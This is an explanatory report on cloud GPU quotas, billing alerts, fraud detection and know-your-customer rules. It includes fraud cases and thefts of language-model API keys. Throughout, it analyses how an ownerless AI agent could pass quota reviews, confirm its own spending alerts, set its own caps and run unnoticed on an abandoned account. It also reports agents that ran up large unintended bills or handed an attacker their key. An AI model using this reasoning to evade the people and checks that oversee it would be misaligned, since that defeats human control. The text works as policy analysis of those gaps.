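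Some providers also ask what the GPU is for. Singhal was told it was "crucial" to explain the planned work in the description field of Microsoft's form. Vultr's *How can I increase my account limits* tells customers to explain clearly the intended use, the resources they expect to need and the timeline.

The provider can check that explanation against its own records, which show how old the account is, what the customer has rented, whether the charges cleared and whether the region has spare GPUs. It knows much less about what the customer's software does. In its customer agreement, AWS promises not to access a customer's content except as needed to maintain or provide the service or to comply with the law. A reviewer could see that the programmer has run one small server since March, but would normally have to trust what the programmer said about the language model.

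Google Cloud says that automated systems evaluate most quota requests. According to AWS documentation quoted in an answer on its support forum, *Prioritise quota limit increase for Amazon Simple Notification Service SMS*, AWS approves small increases automatically and sends larger ones to its support staff, who can approve a request in full, in part or not at all. An increase may take a couple of days to take effect.

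Some quotas rise without a request. When a customer's peak use gets close to the limit, the tool described in Google Cloud's *Quota adjuster* tries to raise the limit, typically by 10 to 20 percent. At 20 percent a time, a limit of 100 processors would pass 800 after 12 increases. A customer who starts with a GPU limit of zero can't grow this way, because there is no use to measure. The customer usually has to request the first GPU, and that request is one of the few points after signup where a provider might ask for an explanation of anything.

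### Why a provider refuses

A provider may refuse a quota increase to an applicant with a short payment history, even if every charge has cleared. In *Can't access GPUS_ALL_REGIONS in quotas Google Cloud*, Majed quoted Google's message: "Based on your service usage history, you are not eligible for quota increase". Someone replied that Google's customers pay at the end of the billing cycle, so a larger quota means Google extends more credit. Google may require advance payment for some increases, according to its documentation, quoted in the forum post *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*.

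Providers can refuse even a good customer when resources are scarce. The same documentation lists the availability of resources among Google's criteria, along with how long the applicant has been a customer. Approval doesn't reserve a machine, so a customer with unused quota may find that a region has run out. When Vo (2026), in *Quota increase for A100 A10 GPUs*, asked for more GPUs on Azure, a Microsoft moderator first suggested checking whether the chosen regions offered those models.

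The third reason is suspected fraud, which is the hardest for an applicant to recognize. Google's *How to request more project quota* says Google considers previous abuse penalties and what most legitimate customers use. A request for 500 GPUs from a week-old account would stand out from that typical use, whether it came from a thief, a well-funded start-up or an agent.

The applicant often can't tell which reason applied. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a Google customer with active billing asked for one GPU to train a Korean text-to-speech model. Google's system automatically refused, with the message "We cannot grant the preferred quota at this moment." The customer expected to use the GPU for 50 to 100 hours a month, at a cost of $35 to $140. Running it nonstop for 30 days at those rates would have cost about $500 to $1,000. That is a small amount of credit, so a shortage of GPUs or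 a fixed rule about new accounts seems at least as likely a reason as a judgment that this customer wouldn't pay.

Google Cloud discloses some of its criteria, but says it keeps those for automated reviews secret to be fair to all customers and to prevent attempts to manipulate the process. Vultr is more open. Its staff review every request by hand, and it says they consider the account's reputation, past use and compliance with its terms, and expect a good billing history. Runpod mentions only "account history". AWS has an automatic adjustment feature like Google's, and doesn't give detailed reasons when the feature turns down an increase. A customer who then applies manually gets more of an explanation. It is unknown how Microsoft weighs payment history against scarcity or suspected fraud.

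An ownerless agent that paid every bill would do well on most of the criteria that providers disclose. Over time, it would have an older account with steady use, a clean billing history and, unless it had misused the service, no abuse penalties. If a provider asked about the intended use, the agent would have to explain it, which a language model can do convincingly.

### What the AWS agreement allows

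AWS normally bills monthly, but its customer agreement lets it bill more often if it reasonably suspects that an account is fraudulent or at risk of non-payment. For the customer with eight GPUs, billing daily instead of monthly would cut AWS's exposure from $17,280 to $576. If the default card fails, AWS may charge any other valid payment method on the account. It may also charge interest of 1.5 percent a month on late payments, or about $259 on the $17,280 bill, but this won't deter a customer who never intended to pay.

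AWS can suspend an account immediately, on notice to the customer, if it reasonably determines that any of the following is true:

- The customer's use poses a security risk, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, or could be fraudulent.
- The customer has seriously breached the agreement.
- The customer hasn't paid.
- The customer has stopped operating in the ordinary course, or has entered bankruptcy, dissolution or a similar process.

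If the problem can't be fixed, or the customer hasn't fixed it within 30 days of the suspension, AWS can end the agreement immediately. AWS can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. The agreement forbids customers from using the services in a way intended to exceed quotas, which would cover someone who opened five accounts to get five times the allowance.

The last ground for suspension could apply to an agent with no owner. If a company dissolves and its software keeps renting servers, AWS may suspend the account even if every bill is paid. The company also can't transfer its agreement to the software without AWS's written consent. But AWS would have to learn that the company had dissolved before it could suspend the account on this ground, and successful monthly payments would give it no reason to check.

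### Ho Jun Jia and the December bill

Quotas and billing terms work only if the provider's staff enforce them. Ho, the Singaporean who impersonated the Riot Games co-founder Marc Merrill, got AWS to relax both. According to The New Paper's *Singaporean impersonated US game developer chairman to buy $7m of cloud services* (2022), Ho had first opened an AWS account with his own details in 2016 to mine cryptocurrency, but AWS barred him after a few months because he couldn't pay.

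In 2017 Ho forged US driving licences for users of a dark-web forum, and in return its owner gave him the personal and card details of about 70 people. Ho recognized Merrill's name among them. In October he took over Merrill's online American Express account and diverted its emails to an address that resembled Merrill's own. On 3 November he opened an AWS account in Merrill's name.

The US indictment, as Threatpost summarized it, described Merrill as a large existing AWS customer and alleged that Ho exploited that standing. Ho also invented a persona named Daniel Piers, a kind of assistant, to correspond with AWS. The extra capacity and deferred billing that Ho allegedly obtained would have raised the number of machines and the wait in the exposure formula.

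AWS suspended the account for verification more than once, and each time Ho produced documents from Merrill's card account. He also supplied a forged driving licence with a photograph of Merrill that he had found online. The reason for these checks isn't known. They show that AWS sometimes asks for identity evidence after signup, and that a person with access to the victim's records could provide it.

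The bills grew quickly:

| Month | Computing from AWS | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | About $0.1 million | Probably paid with Merrill's card |
| December 2017 | $1.87 million | The charges failed, and Ho persuaded AWS to continue |
| January 2018 | $3.21 million | AWS suspended the account on 27 January |

The November figure is the $5.2 million total minus the other two months. It is close to the $135,000 payment that Brewster (2019) reported in Forbes, which went through on Merrill's card in December. Riot Games used the same card to pay for its real AWS services, so a large AWS charge would have looked familiar to the card issuer and to Merrill's financial staff, who paid some of the bills.

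The clearest warning came when the December charges failed. In January Ho used an average of about $119,000 of computing a day, enough to rent 1,650 GPUs around the clock at $3 an hour each. If AWS had stopped the service when the charges failed, it would have avoided most of January's $3.21 million. AWS acted only after several emails asking for payment went unanswered.

Ho obtained about $250,000 of computing from Google in the same way. The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022) reports that the providers refunded the payments made in Merrill's name, so they bore the loss. Ho also opened an AWS account in the name of a man called Harold Borland and used it to obtain $21 of computing. The sources don't explain why he got so little, but Borland's name may not have come with the credit that Merrill's did.

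Ho used this computing to mine some of the roughly 1,468 units of the cryptocurrency Ether he mined during the scheme, which were then worth between S$818,000 and S$2.14 million. He pleaded guilty in Singapore to 12 charges, including drug use, and the court took 15 more into consideration. At his sentencing in June 2022, District Judge Brenda Tan noted that he had repaid nothing.

### Charles Parks and the replacement accounts

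Parks used companies he really ran instead of a famous stranger's name. In 2021 he opened five accounts with a Seattle provider and obtained more than $2.5 million of computing from it. He obtained more than $969,000 of computing from another provider in Redmond, Washington. Prosecutors didn't name either company, but DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* notes that AWS is based in Seattle and Microsoft in Redmond.

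A new account would not have given Parks the computing power he wanted. According to Creative Collaboration's *Alleged cryptojacking scheme consumed $3.5M of stolen computing to make just $1M* (2024), the indictment alleged that he repeatedly requested machines with GPUs from the Seattle provider and launched tens of thousands of them. Running 10,000 machines at once, at $3 an hour each, would have cost about $2.5 million in three and a half days.

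Parks also obtained deferred billing, according to the court filings and plea hearing cited in the US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*. Prosecutors didn't explain exactly how he persuaded the providers. The online training business he invented for one of them would have given an innocent reason for heavy computing use, which a reviewer couldn't easily check from billing records.

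The providers noticed Parks's "questionable data usage" and mounting unpaid balances and asked him about them, but he deflected their questions. The Seattle provider eventually suspended accounts for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". According to Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, Parks allegedly twice began using a new account within a day of losing the previous one.

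A quota applies to a single account, so it limits a customer's total debt only if the provider recognizes the customer when they open another. Links between Parks's accounts might have exposed him, but the public record doesn't show whether the provider looked for any. The provider lost an average of at least $500,000 per account across five accounts.

Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. The judge sentenced him to a year and a day and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz bought with the proceeds, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York.

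In Parks's case, unlike Ho's, the providers asked about usage as well as debts. But prosecutors mention the two together, and Parks's balances were already growing by then, so it is unclear whether anyone would have questioned the same usage on a paid-up account.

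## Detecting unusual bills

A thief who hijacks an established account benefits from its high quota, genuine card and years of paid bills. A sudden rise in spending can still expose the thief if somebody notices it before the bill becomes large.

### From a running machine to an alert

Suppose a small company runs an online shop on a rented server, and at noon on Monday a thief starts a second, much larger machine on its account. The company can learn of this from its bill only after five steps:

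1. The provider meters the usage, such as the hours the machine runs and the data it stores and sends.
2. Billing software puts a price on each quantity, after any discount or free allowance.
3. The software adds up the charges by account, service and day.
4. It compares the total with a budget that the company has set, or with a forecast made from past spending.
5. If the total is too high, it emails the company or starts an automatic response that the company arranged in advance.

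*AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers, InfoQ, 2026) reports that CloudTrail, the AWS log of actions taken in an account, records the launch of a machine within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. If the thief launched a machine on Monday, the shop could learn of it that day from the log or on Tuesday from the bill.

The amount lost before anyone can stop the thief is roughly:

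loss = spending per hour × (billing delay + wait for the next check + time to respond)

Wiggers describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 AWS bill in one day. Attackers had stolen its access keys and used them to run Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out such models. With the cost data a day late, the attackers could have spent the whole $14,000 before a cost alert reached anyone.

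Automatic responses based on cost have the same problem. An AWS customer can set a budget that triggers a policy blocking further use, but AWS checks the budget only when it refreshes the spending figures. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a thief could carry on for hours before the block took effect.

InfoQ's article favours alerts on the launch itself. These suit the shop, which rarely starts a new machine. A company that starts hundreds of machines a day would have to limit the alerts to expensive machine types or unfamiliar regions, or its staff would soon ignore them.

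### What counts as unusual

A budget is a fixed amount, so the customer has to guess a sensible figure. Anomaly detection works out the figure from the account's own history. In a simple version, the software calculates the average daily spending and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day strays from that average. It then sends an alert when

today's spending > average + 3 × standard deviation

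If the shop averages $100 a day with a standard deviation of $15, the limit is 100 + 3 × 15 = $145. A hijacked key that brings the day's bill to $400 exceeds the average by 20 standard deviations, so the alert is certain. The same bill produces no alert on the account of a customer who spends that much every day:

| Account | Average day | Standard deviation | Alert above | Today | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
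| Shop on an ordinary day | $100 | $15 | $145 | $120 | No |
| Shop with a hijacked key | $100 | $15 | $145 | $400 | Yes |
| Shop during a sale | $100 | $15 | $145 | $190 | Yes |
| Customer who always spends about $400 | $400 | $15 | $445 | $400 | No |

An ownerless agent that rented the same machines every day would belong in the last row. During its first few days, the provider would have no average to compare its bills with. The provider could compare them with other new customers' bills instead, but many ordinary businesses spend $400 a day.

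A budget would take much longer to reveal the hijacked key. Suppose the shop has a monthly budget of $3,500 and has spent $500 when the theft begins on the sixth day of the month. At $400 a day, the bill reaches the budget on the eighth day of the theft, whereas the daily comparison can reveal the theft as soon as the first day's figures arrive.

The sale in the third row is a false positive. If daily spending varied randomly along a bell curve, it would be more than three standard deviations above average about once in 741 days. One customer can put up with a false alarm every two years, but a provider watching a million accounts would get about 1,350 a day. The real number would be higher, because spending also jumps when a company launches a product or does its month-end accounting. Software can allow for regular patterns, for example by comparing Mondays with other Mondays, but it can't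 predict irregular events such as a sale.

The average also has to change as the customer grows, so a thief's spending can raise the alert limit. If the software recalculates the shop's figures from the latest 30 days, one day at $400 raises the limit from $145 to about $277. A second raises it to $349, and a third to $403. On the fourth day of the theft, a $400 bill no longer triggers an alert, so an owner who was away for the first three gets no more warnings. To prevent this, the software can leave flagged days out of the average until somebody confirms that the spending was intended.

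Customers can also monitor spending on each service separately, as InfoQ's article recommends for Bedrock. Suppose a larger company spends an average of $10,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and $50 of this goes on language models, with a standard deviation of $10. If a thief uses $2,000 of language models in a day, the total rises to $12,000, which is still below the limit of $13,000. But language-model spending rises to $2,050, far above its own limit of $80.

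### Stolen access to language models

Thieves used to exploit hijacked accounts mainly by mining cryptocurrency. Many now steal access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. They usually need only an API key, the secret string that a customer's software sends with each request. The model runs on the AI company's machines, so the thief doesn't have to start a server and doesn't trigger the launch alerts that would protect the online shop.

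In November 2026, Google's security business Mandiant described several such thefts in Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies. Thieves ran up more than $100,000 of charges in a single day at some of these organizations, and at some the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the thieves' access. Mandiant contrasted these spikes with cryptocurrency mining, which tends to use up resources gradually. When charges rise this fast, a one-day billing delay can cost the victim $100,000.

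The charges rise quickly because many people may be using one stolen key. Muncaster reports that some criminals specialize in getting access and others in reselling it through services that combine many stolen accounts. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* reports that criminals can feed a stolen key into a resale service within minutes. Unit 42, which investigated a similar case, also blames the rapid rise on fragmented billing systems and cloud services that scale without limit by default. According to Smith, the charges in that case reached nearly $1 million before the victim contained the theft.

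A much smaller victim was a team of three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports that somebody used their Google key to run up $82,314.44 in 48 hours in February 2026. That averages $1,715 an hour. At that rate, the charges would have passed a normal month's bill in a little over six minutes.

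Any sensible statistical limit would have flagged this jump. One of the developers called it "obvious abuse" on Reddit and wrote that providers should automatically halt such abnormal usage or ask the customer to confirm it. Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their own keys. The details come from the developers, who dispute claims that they knowingly exposed the key. Whoever exposed it, the service kept accepting requests long after the charges had become abnormal for the team.

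### How victims find out

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, had an API key stolen in March 2026. According to METR (2026), a researcher was running AI agents on a personal AWS server behind a login page, but a flaw in the researcher's app silently switched off the login. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key, and received it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of AI services, an average of nearly $29,000 a day.

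METR gives several reasons for missing this. Its own tests use models very heavily and often produce error messages, so neither high usage nor a burst of errors looked strange. Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the AI company had refused for exceeding a rate limit. The AI company had given METR free usage, so METR received no bill, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

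METR eventually recognized that the extra usage wasn't part of any evaluation. An anomaly detector couldn't have determined this from the amounts alone, because a large new evaluation and a large theft both raise usage. Telling them apart requires someone who knows what the organization meant to run. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and reduced the number of uninformative alerts.

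Railway, which hosts applications for software developers, discovered a theft from a different kind of evidence, unusual requests to the service that stores finished applications. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an attacker broke into Railway's systems at 07:28 UTC on 20 October, and an alert about the requests reached an engineer at 13:58, six and a half hours later. Railway removed the attacker the next morning, about 26 hours after the break-in. By then the attacker had been able to decrypt stored settings, which can include API keys, from up to 100,000 customer workspaces.

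The stolen keys worked at AI companies, so the charges appeared on those companies' bills to Railway's customers. An anomaly detector watching Railway's own spending would not have detected them. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* puts the fraudulent charges at roughly $740,000. Railway asked the AI companies for refunds and promised to cover any they refused. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many companies, refused.

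Victims often detect a theft because they know what they intended to buy, and they complain because they want their money back. Until a victim complains, the provider has less reason to investigate, because the usage looks like a sale and a fast-growing customer may produce the same figures.

### Spending that nobody stole

Owners can also be surprised by bills that their own software runs up. The agent that scanned a hobbyist network in May 2026 had permission to use its operator's AWS account, and it ran up $6,531 in a day. Lan Tian, who runs part of that network, wrote the first-hand account, which relies on the operator's own messages for the bill, as Kelly notes on the blog of the software company Waxell. The operator wrote of stopping the agent because of "the cost too high and much charges on card". The operator seems to have learned of the spending from the card charges, later than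 a budget alert would have flagged it.

Cross adds that each of the five servers had 48 virtual processors, though a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. If the servers accounted for the whole bill, each would have cost about $54 an hour. General-purpose machines of that size normally cost a few dollars an hour, so other charges, perhaps for network traffic, probably made up most of the total. An alert when the servers launched would have exposed the mistake but wouldn't have shown how large the bill would become.

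Charging the card early limits the provider's exposure, and each charge also gives the cardholder another chance to notice the spending. If a provider charged the card after every $500 of usage, a customer losing money as fast as the Mexican developers did would be charged about every 18 minutes, ignoring any delay in the billing data. Someone whose bank sends a message for each payment might notice within the first hour.

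A large company may take much longer to notice an unusual bill. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on Claude for a failed coding project, and that the spending went unnoticed for nearly five months. That is about $12,000 a day, enough to alarm any small business, but the model was being used by Amazon's own project, so no outside victim had a reason to complain. Amazon sells cost-monitoring tools to its cloud customers, so it almost certainly had the technology to notice the spending.

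If an agent had no owner, there would be no human customer to be surprised by the bill. If the agent rented more machines because its income had grown, the provider's software might detect the change and email the address on the account, which the agent itself might control. The agent could then truthfully confirm that it had intended the spending.

A forgotten agent that still charges a person's card is easier to discover than one that spends its own earnings from a wallet only it controls. The cardholder, a relative or an executor may eventually ask about a card payment they don't recognize, whereas the agent with its own wallet has no such person to question its payments.

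### The provider's own monitoring

Billing alerts go to the customer, and the provider does not have to act on them. Providers run separate monitoring to protect themselves and other customers. This monitoring can use information from many accounts, such as the same pattern of use appearing on fifty new ones. The results go to the provider's staff or directly to software that suspends accounts, and customers usually see only the action that follows.

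Mistakes are therefore more serious, because a wrongful suspension can take a business offline, while a customer can delete a mistaken email in seconds. On 19 May 2026, five months before the theft of its customers' keys, Railway lost access to its main Google Cloud account. Random Chaos' *Railway Hit by 8-Hour Outage*, which summarizes Railway's incident report, says that Google's automated systems had wrongly suspended Railway and other customers without warning. Google restored access within nine minutes, but machines and disks took much longer to recover, and Railway's service was down for about eight hours.

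A provider that suspended accounts using the three-standard-deviation rule would cut off about 1,350 of every million honest customers each day. It needs stronger evidence than an unusual total. It could look at how the customer's machines are working, which it already partly measures to bill for them.

Solanas, Hernandez-Castro and Dutta (2014) tested this idea in *Detecting fraudulent activity in a cloud using privacy-friendly data aggregates*. They built a cloud from three mini-PCs running OpenStack, free software for operating a cloud. Every five seconds, its metering component recorded each virtual machine's processor use, its read and write speeds, and how fast it sent and received data over the network. They call this billing data, though it is far more detailed than the dollar amounts on an invoice. Collecting it is less intrusive than inspecting the contents of a customer's network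 traffic.

The researchers then recorded five kinds of activity:

- ordinary data-processing jobs;
- heavy calculation;
- cryptocurrency mining;
- an attack in which 50 virtual machines flooded another with traffic;
- a network failure.

They used the resulting 36,004 samples to compare several classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories. The best was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a sample through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the machine receives more than a certain amount of data per second. To test the forest, the researchers divided the samples into ten parts, trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. The forest classified 97.5 percent of the samples correctly.

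The flood of traffic was easy to recognize. Mining was harder to separate from legitimate computation, because both keep the processor busy. The forest detected mining partly by its network use, since the miners regularly exchanged data with a pool, a group that shares the work and the proceeds. It couldn't reliably tell Bitcoin mining from Litecoin mining, so the researchers treated them as one activity.

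With an error rate of 2.5 percent, the system would make about 18 wrong decisions out of 720 per machine every hour. Solanas and colleagues therefore proposed judging an hour's samples together. In a small simulation with one virtual machine for each kind of activity, tolerating 4 percent errors was enough to classify every case correctly.

A commercial cloud would be a much harder test. Its customers render films, simulate molecules and train language models, and some of this work will resemble mining more closely than anything in the experiment. Solanas and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as the variety of work grew, and suggested using the method only to select machines for closer inspection. The way they divided the data may also have inflated the accuracy they measured. Samples recorded a few seconds apart in the same run could have ended up in both the training and test data, so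 the forest may have been recognizing particular runs. A better test would use runs, customers and machines that were not in the training data.

False alarms also increase with the number of machines checked. If a provider checked a million machines every hour and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would get 1,000 false alarms an hour. Even a perfect classifier would identify only what a machine was being used for, and a website run by an ownerless agent should produce much the same measurements as the freelance programmer's.

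### Caps that stop the spending

A hard spending cap stops the service when the bill reaches a set amount, without waiting for anybody to read an email, but it has to count the money quickly enough. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from another Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which a financial company used an AI agent to reconcile its accounts. The agent repeatedly tried to correct a corrupted entry, making more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000.

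No attacker was involved. A cap that relied on day-old billing data would have taken effect long after the agent had finished. The requests cost about $3.33 each, so a $500 cap that counted each request as it arrived would have stopped the agent after about 150 requests, probably in less than a minute.

Google has new Gemini API users prepay for credit by default, which works as a cap. It should protect a team like the Mexican developers from an $82,000 bill if they keep only a small balance. Stripe Projects also caps spending, at $100 a month by default. Caps still weren't available everywhere in spring 2026. METR couldn't set one on its stolen key in March, and its later improvements included alerts rather than a limit for every key.

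Companies also have reasons not to want a hard cap. The online shop may exceed its budget on its busiest day of the year, and a cap would then close the shop when it was earning the most. A sensible compromise is to set tight caps on test projects and AI agents, but use only alerts for systems that serve customers.

Errors in the billing software are another risk. In July 2026, some AWS customers' estimated bills rose from a few cents to billions of dollars (Shanklin, 2026, *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike*). Amazon said the estimates did not reflect actual usage or charges. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* attributes the error to a faulty update to the estimation software. Any cap that used those figures would have shut down customers who had spent almost nothing.

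A cap works whether or not anyone complains, so it would stop an ownerless agent as reliably as it would a thief. But the account holder usually chooses the amount. An agent that needed $400 of computing a day could set its cap a little higher, to protect itself from its own mistakes, and keep running.

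## Identity rules that apply whether or not the customer pays

Unlike a spending cap, a know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who holds the account. Banks have had to run these checks for decades, even on customers who have never missed a payment. Cloud providers in the United States mostly don't have to, although the government has been considering a rule for them since 2021.

### What a KYC check establishes

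Before a US bank opens an account for the freelance programmer, it collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number. It then checks enough of these against a passport, a credit file or other records to reasonably believe it knows who the programmer is. The bank then has the name of a real person whom the police or a court can look for later.

A fraud score estimates whether the provider will lose money, so it can disagree with a KYC check about the same customer:

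| Customer | Likely fraud score | Likely KYC result |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with a passport and a paid-up account | Low | Pass |
| Student with a passport, a prepaid card and a VPN | High | Pass |
| Person using real details who never means to pay | Low until a bill fails | Pass |
| Ownerless agent that pays every bill | Low | Fail, because there is nobody to identify |

The last row holds only if the check works and nobody else opened the account. A check can fail, as when AWS kept Ho's account open after he supplied a forged driving licence. If the programmer passes a check and later abandons the software, the provider still knows whom to contact.

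### Who has identified the payer

A cloud provider that runs no KYC check of its own still benefits a little from other companies' checks, although it doesn't see their files. What reaches the provider depends on the payment:

| Payment | Who has probably identified somebody | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The issuer | Card number, stated name, address match, approval |
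| Company's virtual card | The card company, which checked the business | Card number, approval |
| Gift card | Often nobody | Card number, approval |
| Stablecoin sent from an exchange | The exchange | Wallet address |
| Stablecoin sent from a private wallet | Possibly an exchange that handled the coins earlier | Wallet address |

An investigator with a court order could trace most of these payments to a name, but a customer who pays without complaint gives nobody a reason to do so.

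Stablecoin issuers will probably have to do more checking. A rule on their anti-money-laundering and sanctions programmes reached the White House for approval on 18 November 2026, according to the US government's *Executive Order Review Search Results*. It comes from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which also writes the identity rules for banks. But an issuer deals directly only with those who buy tokens from it or redeem them, so an agent that earned stablecoins from other holders and spent them on servers might never become the issuer's customer.

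FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to make financial companies collect and pass on identifying information for much smaller cross-border transfers, and to extend the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The plan would have helped investigators more than cloud providers, because the information passes between financial companies and doesn't reach the merchant.

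### When the customer is a company

A company's name doesn't show who is behind it, so US rules require a bank to identify each beneficial owner (anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company) and one person who controls the company. If the programmer and two friends start a company and own 40, 40 and 20 percent, the bank must identify the two larger owners. If the friend with 20 percent runs the company, the bank must identify that friend too.

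A cloud provider selling to the same company may get only the company's name, a contact and a card. The provider can confirm that the company exists, but public records in many US states don't list the owners.

The United States had planned to collect the names of companies' owners in a central database, which banks had hoped to use for their own checks. Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, reported in August that FinCEN had permanently exempted US businesses from disclosing their true owners to it. Banks still have to ask each company about its owners, but they have lost a way to check the answers.

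In November, FinCEN proposed changing what banks ask. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026) lists three changes:

- The rule would state explicitly that banks may seek extra information about owners.
- It would make permanent an existing relief, under which banks needn't identify the owners again each time a company opens another account.
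- It would specify what banks must collect about each owner. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) connects the proposal with owners' immigration status.

The second change saves honest companies a lot of repeated paperwork, but it also means a bank's record of a company's owners may be as old as the company's first account there. Suppose a company's only owner dies and its software keeps trading. If the software then applied for a second account at the same bank, the bank could rely on what the owner told it years earlier, unless something else prompted it to ask again.

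### The US proposal on foreign customers

In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for cloud customers. The order was a response to espionage and hacking by foreign attackers, who rented American servers, used them briefly and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. They also bought from foreign resellers, who might not record who their customers were.

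Commerce published its proposal three years later. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would make every US provider of "infrastructure as a service" write and follow a customer identification programme. That term covers rented servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software, including free trials. It also covers proxy services, but not the registration of domain names. A provider would have to:

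1. collect each customer's name, address, email addresses, phone numbers, means and source of payment, and the network addresses used to reach the account;
2. work out whether the customer or any beneficial owner is foreign;
3. verify the foreign ones, using documents, other records or both, until it has a reasonable belief about who they are;
4. follow a written plan when verification fails, which could mean refusing the account, watching it more closely or closing it, with a way for legitimate customers to put mistakes right.

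Commerce left out national identification numbers because commenters persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. It thought many providers already collected the other details. The main change would therefore be the third step, since most providers now use these details to judge a payment rather than to establish who the customer is.

The second step is the weak point, because providers would have to decide who is American largely from what customers tell them, and they wouldn't have to verify the identity of Americans. The Commerce Department asked commenters whether the listed data would be enough to tell foreign customers from others.

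An ownerless agent doesn't fit the proposal's definitions. A beneficial owner is an individual who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it, and an individual is "any natural person". A provider that asked who owned such an agent's account couldn't get a true answer, and would have to follow its plan for failed verification. But if the agent were running on an account that an American had opened and abandoned, the provider wouldn't have to ask, because the proposal requires checks on new beneficial owners and nobody has replaced the old one.

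Commerce has not finalized the proposal. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records the close of public comments on 29 April 2024 as its last step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a March 2025 copy of the text, lists it as proposed and not enacted. The White House's list from early December 2026 contains no such rule. Commerce could still revive it, because leaving a rule off the list doesn't withdraw it.

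The proposal also drew on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, to require cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models and to make foreign resellers identify their buyers. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register confirms that a later order revoked the relevant part of 14110. The same notice extends the national emergency behind Executive Order 13984 for another year and lists that order without noting any revocation. Commerce therefore still has authority to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but it has not used that authority in the nearly six years since the order.

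### Sanctions lists and the new chip rule

Sanctions already apply to cloud providers. US companies may not do business with people and organizations on the Treasury's sanctions list, even those that pay in advance. The ban also covers unlisted companies that are at least half owned by listed people.

Screening software compares a customer's details with the list and allows for different spellings, since one name can have several versions in the Latin alphabet. This loose matching produces many false positives for people with common names. A bank can usually clear them by comparing dates of birth, but a cloud provider may have only a name and a billing address. The list also includes some cryptocurrency wallet addresses, which a provider can match exactly.

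A search that finds nothing shows only that the details the customer gave aren't on the list. A search for an ownerless agent would normally find nothing, unless its wallet or the name on its account was on the list.

The closest thing to an identity rule for large computing purchases is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The United States already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre outside China. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's name for AI, says the rule is meant to stop companies getting round the restrictions in this way.

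The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter knows the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based there. Data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including the customers' indirect owners. A data centre that later starts serving such companies also needs a licence, and one that was already serving them has 90 days to get it. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

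According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. Renting that many at $3 an hour each would cost about $1.6 million a month. The total can include chips in several data centres if the centres share work as one system.

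This rule depends on scale and on nationality, judged by where a company has its headquarters. Most cloud customers are far too small for it to matter, and an agent that belongs to no company has no headquarters to judge by. Still, the operator of a data centre close to the threshold would have reason to find out who its larger customers are, because under US export rules a company can't avoid "knowledge" by deliberately ignoring the facts.

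The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that the government never enforced. The EU's AI Act also sets a threshold based on the computing used to train a model. The Act's duties fall on the model's developer, so it doesn't require cloud providers to check who their customers are.

### Should compute providers have to know their customers?

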